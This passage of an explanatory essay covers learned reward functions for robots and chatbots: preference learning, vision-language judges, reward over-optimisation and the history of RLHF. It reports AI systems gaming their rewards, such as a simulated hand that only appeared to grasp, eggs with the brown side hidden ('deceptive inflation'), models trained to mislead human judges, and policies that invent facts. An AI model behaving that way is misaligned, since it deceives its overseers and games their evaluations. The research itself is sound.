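A person demonstrating a task can't concentrate on everything. Merker and colleagues give the example of teaching a robot to carry a knife across a cluttered kitchen. The teacher might steer well clear of the hot stove and the overhead rack but not always keep the knife away from people. A robot that treats these demonstrations as correct will learn that distance from people matters little.

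As an invented example, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the demonstrations suggest a weight of 0.8 for distance from the stove and 0.1 for distance from people, each plus or minus 0.1. If the true weight for distance from people is 0.6, the robot starts with a confident but wrong estimate, and it wastes its first few questions correcting that estimate before it can learn anything new.

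Merker and colleagues' method sorts the features into groups before the robot asks for any comparisons. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about features the teacher handled consistently, such as the stove. It discards the estimates for features the teacher neglected, so the robot starts with no assumed preference about distance from people. A language model identifies features that are probably irrelevant to the task, such as distance from a banana, and the method sets their weights close to zero. The algorithm then chooses the comparison expected to reduce its uncertainty most, usually between two movements that pass the person at different distances. The robot also tells the person which feature is uncertain and asks them to concentrate on it.

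In simulations, the new starting point improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a scene where the demonstrations reflected neither the distance to a person nor whether a sharp utensil pointed at them.

The user study had 12 participants and used a coffee mug instead of a knife. A simulated teacher had neglected either the distance to a laptop or the distance to a person, and participants answered ten questions about each case under four conditions. The new starting point and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants didn't significantly prefer having them, and some disliked being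 told to focus on one thing.

That complaint is reasonable, because if people consider only the distance to the person, their answers don't reveal how to balance it against keeping the mug upright. In the simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations peaked early and then fell with more answers. The study also gave participants the four goals and gave the algorithm the correct list of neglected features. It therefore tested whether the questions worked given a correct diagnosis, but not whether the robot could make that diagnosis from real people's demonstrations.

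The researchers learned the reward in a simulated kitchen, then returned to the knife task for a test on a real robot arm. The arm was supposed to keep clear of a stove and a cat and not point the blade at the cat. After ten questions, the new method produced paths that did this, whichever feature the demonstrations had neglected. With the standard method, the arm carried the knife noticeably closer to the cat when the demonstrations had neglected the cat.

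Choosing between videos was also much less physically tiring than demonstrating. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, while a separate group who had corrected a robot by moving its arm rated it at 31.7. The difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

### General reward models for robots

The people who rated the potatoes and the toast would have to start again for a new dish, so many researchers are trying to train one model that can judge a wide range of tasks. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these attempts, most of which estimate how much of a task the robot has completed. The survey cautions that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully, and that an accurate measure of progress may be unsuitable for controlling a robot. A good general model therefore has to both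 agree with reliable judgements and help robots learn.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained such a model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. In a successful recording, they assume that progress rises steadily with time, so a frame three quarters of the way through has a target of 0.75. This rule doesn't work for failures, where progress may stall or reverse. For those, Robometer learns from comparisons that the researchers generate automatically, without asking anyone for new judgements:

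- A successful run is better than a failed run of the same task.
- A run of the requested task is better than a run of a different one.
- A normal video is better than the same video with part of it played backwards.

The rewound videos teach the model to lower its score when a robot undoes its own work, for example by pushing a drawer shut again. They are less useful for eggs, because they show cooked egg turning back into liquid, which never happens in a kitchen. Rewinding a good recording also can't show an overcooked egg, so the model would have to learn about that failure from recordings of real mistakes.

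Liang and colleagues tested whether Robometer ranked successful, mediocre and failed runs in the right order, using 976 new recordings from three universities. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.64. The best version of RoboReward, an earlier general model that rates progress from 1 to 5, scored 0.50. If there are no ties, these scores mean that Robometer put 82% of pairs in the right order and RoboReward 75%. Robometer's score depended largely on adding comparisons and failed runs to its training, since a version trained only to predict progress scored 0.31.

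Robots also learned more from Robometer's rewards than from RoboReward's. π₀, a general policy from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, initially succeeded at one task 20% of the time. After less than 45 minutes of practice on a real arm, it succeeded 85% of the time with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. RoboReward often gave the full reward when the robot picked up the wrong object. People only had to put the objects back between attempts.

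This is strong evidence that a general model can replace a person in judging whether a robot has moved the right object, but weaker evidence that it can judge quality, because the recordings came in only three broad grades. The peeling expert made finer distinctions, such as between a long, thin strip of peel and a long, thick one.

### Vision-language models as judges

Another way to avoid human judges is to ask an existing vision-language model which of two images or videos is closer to the goal. This needs no special reward model in advance, but the vision-language model often gives no answer. When Wu and colleagues used an earlier method to teach a simulated robot to open a drawer, the model gave no answer to 55.5% of the questions. Their own system predicts which pairs the model will be able to tell apart and asks only about those. Unanswered questions fell to 29.6%, and the robot reached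 the same level of success with 960 questions instead of 1,640.

SPEAR averaged a success rate of 88.9% across six simulated tasks, compared with about 65% for the earlier method. It also taught a real Mobile ALOHA robot to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball without demonstrations, using 500 to 720 comparisons per task. A person still had to reset the objects after every attempt, which is harder with a pan of egg than with a drawer.

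Wu and colleagues tested the judges by showing them two frames from a recorded demonstration and asking which showed more progress. They report that the judges were right 92.3% of the time when they gave an answer. The judges were almost always right when the frames were far apart. When the frames were no more than five frames apart, the judges gave no answer to about three quarters of the questions and got only 61.5% of the others right.

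So the judges could recognise large differences but had trouble with small ones. They would find it easy to choose between liquid and cooked egg, but people's preferences matter more for choices like soft curds versus slightly softer ones, which are closer to the cases the judges got wrong. The frame test also doesn't measure agreement with people's tastes.

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) uses a vision-language model to check rewards as well as behaviour. As in Eureka, a language model writes several candidate rewards as code. Ni and colleagues point out that choosing the reward whose policy best completes the task can favour bad behaviour. In a simulated hammering task, for example, a reward based mainly on the nail's position can lead the robot to hit the nail with the hammer's handle.

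Their system instead keeps the candidate that matches the largest share of the judge's comparisons. If the judge prefers clips in which the hammer's head hits the nail, a candidate that doesn't account for the head will get many of those comparisons wrong. This check is quick because it doesn't require training a new policy for every candidate. A neural network learns an additional reward from the images to cover what the code misses, and the robot trains on the sum of the two rewards.

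For scrambled eggs, the code could score what is easy to measure, such as the time taken or the spatula's distance from the pan, and the network could score how the curds look. Ni and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to write the code and Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the clips. They report better results than earlier methods on ten simulated tasks and five real ones. But where Gemini's preferences differ from a person's, both parts of the reward will reflect Gemini's.

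### Learning from the robot's own successes

Some robots improve from their own experience without anyone comparing clips. Physical Intelligence's π*₀.₆, a general robot policy released in 2025, learns this way. According to Torne and colleagues, its reward depends on whether each attempt succeeds and how long it takes. In the version they built for comparison, the robot loses 1 point for every step and another 100 if it fails.

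A second network learns to predict the total from each moment onwards. If the robot is 40 steps from a successful finish, the prediction should be about −40. If a clumsy grasp leaves it 55 steps away, the prediction falls to −55, and the drop of 15 marks the grasp as a mistake. The policy learns from all the attempts, with each action labelled by whether it improved the prediction. When the robot is put to use, it is instructed to take the kind of action that improves the prediction.

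This turns a single verdict at the end of an attempt into feedback throughout it. It works less well when successes are rare. In a simulated task that involved putting bread and a can into the correct boxes, in order and without dropping them, Torne and colleagues' version succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 73% to 79% for learning from an overall preference and 84% for learning from separate qualities. The test used small networks trained from scratch, so it is weak evidence of how well Physical Intelligence's own robots perform.

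To use this reward for scrambled eggs, someone would have to label each finished pan a success or a failure. The reward for successful pans would then differ only by cooking time, so the robot would have a reason to use the highest heat the labeller would accept.

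## How do learned rewards go wrong?

A robot that turns up the heat as far as its labeller will accept is exploiting a learned reward, much as the pour-and-stop robot exploited a hand-written one. Learned rewards can go wrong because the person can't see enough to judge, because the formula that turns choices into rewards wrongly describes how the person chooses, or because the reward model gives wrong rewards for behaviour that nobody has compared.

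### What the judge can't see

A well-known example is a simulated robot hand that people were teaching to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The people judging it saw a flat picture and couldn't tell how far the hand was from the object. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate.

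Besides hiding depth, a video of a pan doesn't show salt, a cold centre or a browned underside, so training a robot on people's choices between videos doesn't reward it for getting these right. It may even reward the robot for getting them wrong, as Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a judge who sees only part of what happened forms a belief about the rest and usually picks the clip with the higher expected reward under that belief.

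Suppose a good egg is worth 10 points and an egg with visible brown patches is worth 0. The robot can fold the brown side under, which spoils the texture and makes the egg worth −1. This egg looks just like a good one from above. A judge who sees a yellow egg thinks there is a 10% chance of brown underneath, so she expects it to be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.9 points. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns to give 8.9 to any egg that looks yellow.

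If the robot browns three eggs in ten, its average scores are:

| What the robot does | Learned score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves brown patches showing | 6.23 | 7.00 |
| Folds brown patches under | 8.90 | 6.70 |
| Leaves brown patches showing, and breaks good eggs open to prove they aren't brown inside | 6.65 | 6.65 |

The last row assumes that breaking open a good egg loses half a point. Folding the brown side under makes people overestimate the robot's work, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. Breaking open good eggs stops people from underestimating those eggs but loses points, which is called overjustification. A robot would still gain from breaking open good eggs even if it had no way to hide the brown.

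Lang and colleagues prove that if what the judge sees depends in a fixed way on what happened, and training on her choices favours a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In the egg example, a suspicious judge isn't much protection, because the robot gains by hiding the brown side unless she suspects it in more than ten out of eleven yellow eggs.

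One remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the judge can see and what she believes about the rest. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where the ordinary method failed. The modified method found the best policy in three, though they acknowledge that one of these successes was luck. In the fourth, the judge's answers didn't contain the information needed to find it. The egg example has the same problem, because the algorithm can learn from the answers only that 0.9 × (value of good egg) + 0.1 × (value of hidden brown egg) comes to 8.9. Values of 10 and −1 fit, but so do 0 and 89, and no number of comparisons between videos taken from above would rule out a reward function in which hidden brown egg has a high value.

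A better view of the egg would prevent this problem. The robot could turn the egg over for the camera, or someone could taste it. Tasting is slow, but Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few slow, complete inspections with many quick, partial ones. The reward model also needs a sensor that detects what the person is judging. If a person marks down a plate for lack of salt and nothing in the robot's observations varies with salt, the model can only attribute the low rating to something else.

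### Is judging easier than cooking?

Better views help only if people can judge what they see. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They compare such tasks to finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip, but anyone can quickly check one.

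They also list exceptions. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as answering it, unless the answer comes with an explanation. Some outcomes are too technical or complex for an unaided person to evaluate, and some effects appear too late for the evaluator to consider. For example, an undercooked egg would look fine in the video even if it made someone ill the next day.

Researchers have tested the assumption mostly on language models, where right and wrong answers are easy to count. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved open-ended mathematics problems and then checked their own solutions step by step. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is encouraging, though a model could have made the two shares equal just by approving every step. But *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that when stronger models wrote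 the answers, the models checking them caught a much smaller share of the wrong ones, presumably because the remaining mistakes were harder to spot.

Producing a good result can also be easier than saying exactly which results are good. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to darts, where hitting a large board is easy but tracing its exact edge may not be. There are many ways to make acceptable scrambled eggs, but it is hard to define exactly what counts as acceptable. Comparisons avoid some of this difficulty, since a judge only has to say which of two plates of eggs is better.

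Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence about human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people a limited time, such as three to ten minutes, to decide whether a language model's answer was correct. Training on human feedback made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks, although nobody had intended to train them to mislead. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering test and by 18.3% on a programming test.

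Leike and colleagues propose giving the judge assistants, which people would train in the same way on simpler tasks. Someone judging a novel written by a machine might have one assistant to summarise the plot and another to check the grammar. Each trained agent could then help people judge a more capable one. There is some early evidence for the first step. The blog post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* reports that critiques written by a language model helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone, though the task wasn't hard for people. Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes would accumulate from one assistant to the next. They also warn that if the assistants overlook some aspect of the result, the new agent may do anything with it. For example, if the assistants check only the colour and texture of scrambled eggs, the robot might serve them cold.

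### When people don't choose as the formula assumes

The 2017 formula assumes that people add up the reward in each clip and usually pick the clip with the higher total. If their departures from this are random, the harm is limited. Suppose a tired judge presses a random key 30% of the time. Soft curds that would have won 82% of comparisons now win about 72%, and the fitted gap between the two clips shrinks from 1.5 points to about 1.0. Soft curds still score higher, and more answers will make up for much of the noise. But if tired judges tend to pick the clip with less movement because it is easier to watch, the reward model will learn that preference, and more answers will only reinforce it.

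Disagreement between judges can look like indifference. If 60 people out of 100 choose soft egg and 40 choose firm, the formula gives soft egg a reward ln(60 ÷ 40) higher, or about 0.4 points. One person who hardly cared, and chose soft egg 60 times out of 100, would produce the same number. The robot then cooks soft eggs for everyone, including the 40 who may dislike them intensely. Learning a separate reward for each eater would solve the problem in this case. Leike and colleagues deliberately leave aside the general question of whose preferences an agent should follow.

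Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object to predicting people's preferences by adding up the rewards in each clip. They compare two clips of a fast-moving car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip contains no damage, so it has the higher total reward, but most people would prefer the second, seemingly because they judge a clip partly by what is about to happen.

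Knox and colleagues therefore replace the total with regret, which measures how much the behaviour in the clip reduced the best result still possible. When actions have predictable effects,

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the highest total reward obtainable from that moment on. The table applies this to two invented clips of eggs:

| | Yellow curds left over a high flame | Pan lifted off the flame, one brown patch |
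|---|---|---|
| V at the start | 10 | 5 |
| Rewards in the clip | 1 | 0.5 |
| V at the end | 3 | 4.5 |
| Regret | 6 | 0 |

A person who judges by total reward would prefer the yellow curds 62% of the time, while one who judges by regret would choose the rescued pan more than 99% of the time.

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, and collected 1,812 choices between pairs of short clips. They measured prediction error with the same kind of loss as in 2017, where guessing scores 0.69 and lower is better. Total reward scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. These scores are equivalent to giving people's actual choices a probability of about 54% and 57%, so regret was better but still left a lot unexplained. Both models led to near-optimal driving when trained on at least a tenth of the choices. With fewer than a hundred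 choices, regret succeeded more often.

The mismatch may do less damage than the egg table suggests. The negative of regret is the clip's reward plus V(end) − V(start), which has the form of potential-based shaping. If people judge by regret, a flexible reward model that assumes they add up rewards will learn the true reward plus this shaping term, and the best policy stays the same. But that argument requires runs of equal length. In the delivery game, runs varied in length because they ended when the van reached its destination or hit a sheep. The learned reward was also a weighted sum of a few features, with little room for a shaping term. Judging by regret also requires people to recognise the best behaviour, which a novice cook may not be able to do.

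Another option is to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments in which people were trained to follow a particular preference model or were asked a question reworded to suit it. Rewording helped, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings. Christiano and colleagues had already given their contractors a simple instruction of this kind, to judge only what they saw happen.

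Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating what people want from how they pursue it also arises, to a lesser extent, when people compare clips. We can fairly safely assume that a judge doesn't always pick the clip she likes less, though in theory she could. It is harder to separate her tastes from her beliefs. She may choose yellow egg because she likes the colour or because she thinks it means the egg is properly cooked. The robot would need to know which, because adding food colouring would give her the colour but wouldn't cook the egg.

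### How training finds the reward model's mistakes

Even if people saw everything and chose exactly as the formula assumes, the reward model would still be an estimate from a limited number of comparisons. It would score some behaviour too high, and a policy trained to maximise the score would tend to learn that behaviour.

In the simplest case, the learned score is the true score plus an independent random error. If true scores have a variance of 1 and errors a variance of 0.25, true quality accounts for 1 ÷ 1.25 = 80% of the variance in learned scores, so an egg that scores 2 points above average is about 1.6 points better. Choosing eggs by the learned score therefore still improves them, though by less than the increase in score. True quality can fall only if the errors behave differently, for example by becoming larger as behaviour becomes less familiar.

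Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising a language model against a learned reward can eventually make its outputs worse. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

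They plotted the gold score against how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The usual measure of this drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. With *d* as its square root, two formulas fitted the results:

gain from choosing the best of *n* answers = d × (α − β × d)

gain from reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

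α describes the early improvement and β the later damage. Choosing the best of *n* means generating *n* answers and keeping the one that scores highest, which gives a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
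| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Teaching the one-legged robot to backflip took only 900 comparisons, but the robot has far fewer ways to behave than a language model.

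Later work found that fewer comparisons support less optimisation, but that collecting more brings slowly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived and tested a rule for the largest true gain available from *M* comparisons and a drift limit of *K*, measured as KL divergence:

largest gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and K)

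When the number of comparisons, *M*, is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires log *M* to be four times as large, so a thousand comparisons would have to become a trillion. The predicted dependence on *M* fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons well. It fitted only slightly less closely when random noise had reversed about a third of the answers, which supports the view that a judge's random mistakes do limited harm. Aouad and colleagues fixed their comparisons in advance, so the rule doesn't cover a system that keeps requesting comparisons of new behaviour.

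In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the apparent improvement was real. In their experiments with small language models, between 41% and 66% of the gain in learned score had no matching gain in gold score. True quality levelled off instead of collapsing. The mistakes that policies exploited depended on the reward model. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about the work of nonexistent people, or about nonexistent places or laws, in at least 97% of test questions. Another gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, and its policies left most ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

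### Success and failure can rise together

Robots have the same problem, and an improving success rate can hide it. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, the general reward model from Liang and colleagues. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate at which the arm opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When training instead used the simulator's own signal of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures stayed almost unchanged.

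Robometer gave successful attempts an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, while the average over all attempts was only 0.32. Most failed attempts achieved very little, so opening any drawer looked good by comparison. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for ideal training with a penalty on drift:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

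Here β is the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, any kind of result becomes more common when its average reward is above the overall average, even if it scores no higher than success.

For example, suppose an egg robot spills most of its eggs and sometimes makes the unstirred omelette that caused trouble for the hand-written reward. With invented scores and β = 1/3, the formula gives:

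| Result | Learned reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good scrambled egg | 0.65 | 20% | 40% |
| Unstirred omelette | 0.60 | 15% | 26% |
| Spilled egg | 0.20 | 65% | 34% |

An engineer who tracked only the success rate would see it double. The reward model would also look accurate, because it ranks good egg first and spilled egg last.

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. In 120 trials, policies opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time before training on Robometer in simulation and 24.2% of the time after, while their success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. In one arrangement of a simulated stacking task, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%.

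Luo and colleagues recommend running the initial policy before training, having a person or simulator label each attempt, and checking whether any kind of failure scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace. This check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. An engineer could run the same check on a few hundred pans of egg, comparing the omelettes' average score with that of the attempts they could replace.

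They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the system puts every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place and scores the new images, so a robot gets no credit for opening the wrong drawer. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer 10.8% of the time and succeeded about as often as the Robometer policies. The fix doesn't suit scrambled eggs, because the mistake there is in the eggs, which the instruction names.

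### A reward that can't train a beginner

One attraction of learning a reward is that engineers could reuse it to train a better robot. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing a learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. The original policy had learned alongside the reward model, as in 2017, and a program had provided the comparisons.

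In one set of experiments, McKinney and colleagues trained Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and varied how much it practised between rounds of questions while keeping the total number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the original policies ran better, but new policies trained on the finished rewards ran worse. They suggest that a runner that improves quickly provides mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learns little about the stages between falling over and running well. A reward model trained mostly on clips of a competent egg robot might likewise be no help to a robot that still misses the pan.

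In a second experiment, an agent had to stay in one of two connected rooms. The original agents seldom visited the other room, so the reward model had few comparisons from there and sometimes gave squares in that room very high scores by accident. Some new agents headed for those squares and earned almost no true reward. Ibarz and colleagues had already seen a similar problem in an Atari game, where a new agent's score under a frozen reward model rose while its real score fell sharply.

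A learned reward can also closely match the true reward in training while depending on a coincidental cue. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes one such reward, trained in a small grid world. In a modified grid, it would have sent the agent to an object that destroyed the goal.

If the original robot works and nobody needs to train another, the engineer can throw the reward away. But McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward is useful only for training the original robot has learned a policy with the help of a reward, and hasn't learned what people want. Their tests used simple environments and artificial judges, so they don't show how often this happens in real environments with human judges.

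### Fresh answers, several models and limits on drift

The most obvious remedy is to keep asking people about what the policy is doing now, so that they can mark down a trick soon after it appears. The Pong agents that played endless volleys had no such ongoing feedback. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

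Fresh feedback also comes after the robot has acted, which is too late for some mistakes. Leike and colleagues give the example of a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients. People could judge such behaviour beforehand, in a simulation or from a description, but someone would have to think of it first.

Averaging several reward models helps when their mistakes differ. In McKinney and colleagues' two-room test, averaging five models reduced the accidental high scores, and every new agent did at least as well as the original. With a single model, almost as many agents did substantially worse as did better. But models trained in similar ways can share mistakes, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that language-model rewards with the same pretraining make correlated errors. Averaging five egg models trained on the same overhead videos would not fix the problem of the cold centre,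 because all five would miss it.

A third remedy is to limit how far the policy may drift from one that people already trust, usually by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

training reward = learned reward − β × drift

Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score reached at a given amount of drift, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings. Wang and colleagues credit the penalty with the levelling off in their experiments. Stopping early is useful if true quality rises before it falls, but it is less useful against wrong-drawer failures, which grew from the start of training. Luo and colleagues found that gentler optimisation only slowed this growth.

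A drift limit also needs a good starting policy. A robot that has learned from a cook's demonstrations has one, and keeping the robot close to it should prevent the stranger ways of earning reward. The backflipping robot started with random movements, so a tight limit would have kept it flailing on the floor.

### Compared with a hand-written reward

When people can see what is wrong, a learned reward is much easier to correct than a hand-written one. The engineer who rewarded yellow pixels had to add a new term with the right weight for each correction, while a judge only has to prefer the cooked egg whenever a clip of raw egg appears.

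On the other hand, an engineer can read a hand-written formula and notice what is missing, such as the landing term that OpenAI's backflip reward lacked. The engineer has to test a neural network instead, and Luo and colleagues' results show that good overall accuracy isn't enough. A formula also applies the same rule in unfamiliar situations, even when the result is bad, while a network's score there may be little more than an accident of training.

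Learning a reward from human comparisons mostly shifts the problem of missing information instead of solving it. The robot's sensors limit both hand-written and learned rewards, and a learned reward also depends on what the judges notice. Comparing videos removes the mistakes that are obvious on video and leaves the others. The engineer with the yellow-pixel formula would discover her mistake as soon as she looked into the pan, but someone who had trained a robot from overhead videos might not discover that the eggs were cold in the centre until someone ate them.

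## Why did the same argument lead to training chatbots on human feedback?

People can recognise a good summary, just as they can recognise good scrambled eggs, but they can't write a formula that scores either one. Researchers had a substitute called ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote, but it is a weak proxy. For example, "the man bit the dog" and "the dog bit the man" share every word and three of their four pairs of neighbouring words, but at most one of them can be accurate.

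The 2017 argument applies to text with few changes. The policy is a language model. Its observation is the user's request (the prompt) plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores those tokens for helpfulness. But a person can read two answers and say which is more helpful, and a reward model can learn from those choices, as one did from clips of backflips.

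### From copied sentences to InstructGPT

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Christiano, tried this with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In the simplest task, people read an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and picked the most positive one. After about 5,000 such choices, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. The researchers also trained a model on a ready-made reward, a program that had learned from Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative. People preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time.

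Summaries were harder. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 judgements and trained one model on feedback alone, without showing it any human summaries. The table shows how often people preferred its summaries to the alternatives:

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96% | 91% |
| Imitation of human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Imitation, then feedback | 80% | 74% |
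| The human summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

People preferred the first three sentences of a text to the trained model's summaries. The model had learned to do something similar, mostly copying whole sentences but skipping greetings and other preamble. The researchers had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but had not mentioned copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and on a sample of 30 Reddit posts, the researchers judged 26 of this model's summaries accurate, compared with eight from the model trained only to imitate. Copying is also quick to check, so labellers in a hurry may have favoured it. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had been judging something other than the quality the model was meant to learn.

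Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues put much more work into the judging in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their judgements against the researchers' own. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. The 2017 system had collected judgements continuously during training, but Ziegler and colleagues had found that this made bad labelling hard to catch in time. Stiennon's team instead collected judgements in large batches and retrained the models between them.

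The result was clearer evidence that feedback improves on imitation alone. People preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to human-written ones 61% of the time. For an imitation-only model ten times as large, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. For a larger feedback model, length accounted for about a third of its lead over imitation.

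Stiennon and colleagues give three reasons why imitation falls short. Training a model to predict a person's words doesn't distinguish between a made-up fact and a harmless synonym. It also encourages the model to reproduce bad summaries as well as good ones. And when the model writes by itself, it can drift from the kind of text it learned from, much as a robot's small errors lead it into unfamiliar situations.

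Both projects covered a few narrow tasks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to almost anything a user might type. They started from GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict the next token of text from the internet, and pointed out that this is a different goal from following instructions helpfully and safely. Their training had three steps:

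1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict which answers they preferred.
3. The imitation-trained model practised on about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored its answers.

OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The largest version beat GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. These figures combine the effects of imitation and feedback. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against what appears to be the model from step 1, which was trained only by imitation, is more relevant to the effect of feedback alone.

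In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source, InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). But it still accepted false premises and gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the training fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mainly 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than to human values in general. Contractors who had produced no training data liked the answers about as much as those who had, which is reassuring, but the test was narrow.

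### What changes without a body

The 2017 argument that some behaviour is too hard to demonstrate is much weaker for chatbots, because anyone who can type can demonstrate a helpful answer. The case for training chatbots on human feedback depends more on the fact that judging an answer often takes less effort than writing one, and that a model that learns from judgements can become better than the people who wrote its examples.

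*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says that judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. This seems right for a summary or a poem, but the saving depends on the task. Choosing between two short summaries takes much less time than writing a good one, while checking a long legal argument properly could take nearly as long as writing it.

Comparisons can help a model improve on its examples because they show which answers are better, even when the better ones are rare. Rafailov and colleagues describe a model that has read a great deal of computer code. It should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but when it writes code it should follow the best programmers in its data, who may be rare. Similarly, if half of all people believe something false, a model that reproduced what people write would repeat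 it in about half its answers on the subject.

The evidence that models trained on feedback write better than people is mixed. Stiennon and colleagues' models beat summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, with no reason to meet a researcher's standard. Labellers gave full marks to only 23% of those summaries, compared with 45% of the larger feedback model's. InstructGPT's result is more persuasive because contractors wrote its examples specifically for training, but it beat a model that imitated the contractors, not the contractors themselves.

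Text also avoids several difficulties that the egg robot would face. A person can compare two answers to exactly the same prompt, whereas a cooked egg can't be returned to its earlier state for a second attempt. Practice is also easier because nothing has to be cleaned between attempts. Ziegler and colleagues had their models write about two million continuations or summaries in each training run. And pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, provides a policy that can already write sentences, so people don't have to start by comparing random movements. A penalty on drift then keeps the model close to that policy.

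A chatbot's answer is easier to judge than a scrambled egg seen on camera, because a labeller can read the whole answer but can't taste the egg. But labellers can't tell from the words alone whether an answer is true, and Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing.

### Training without a separate reward model

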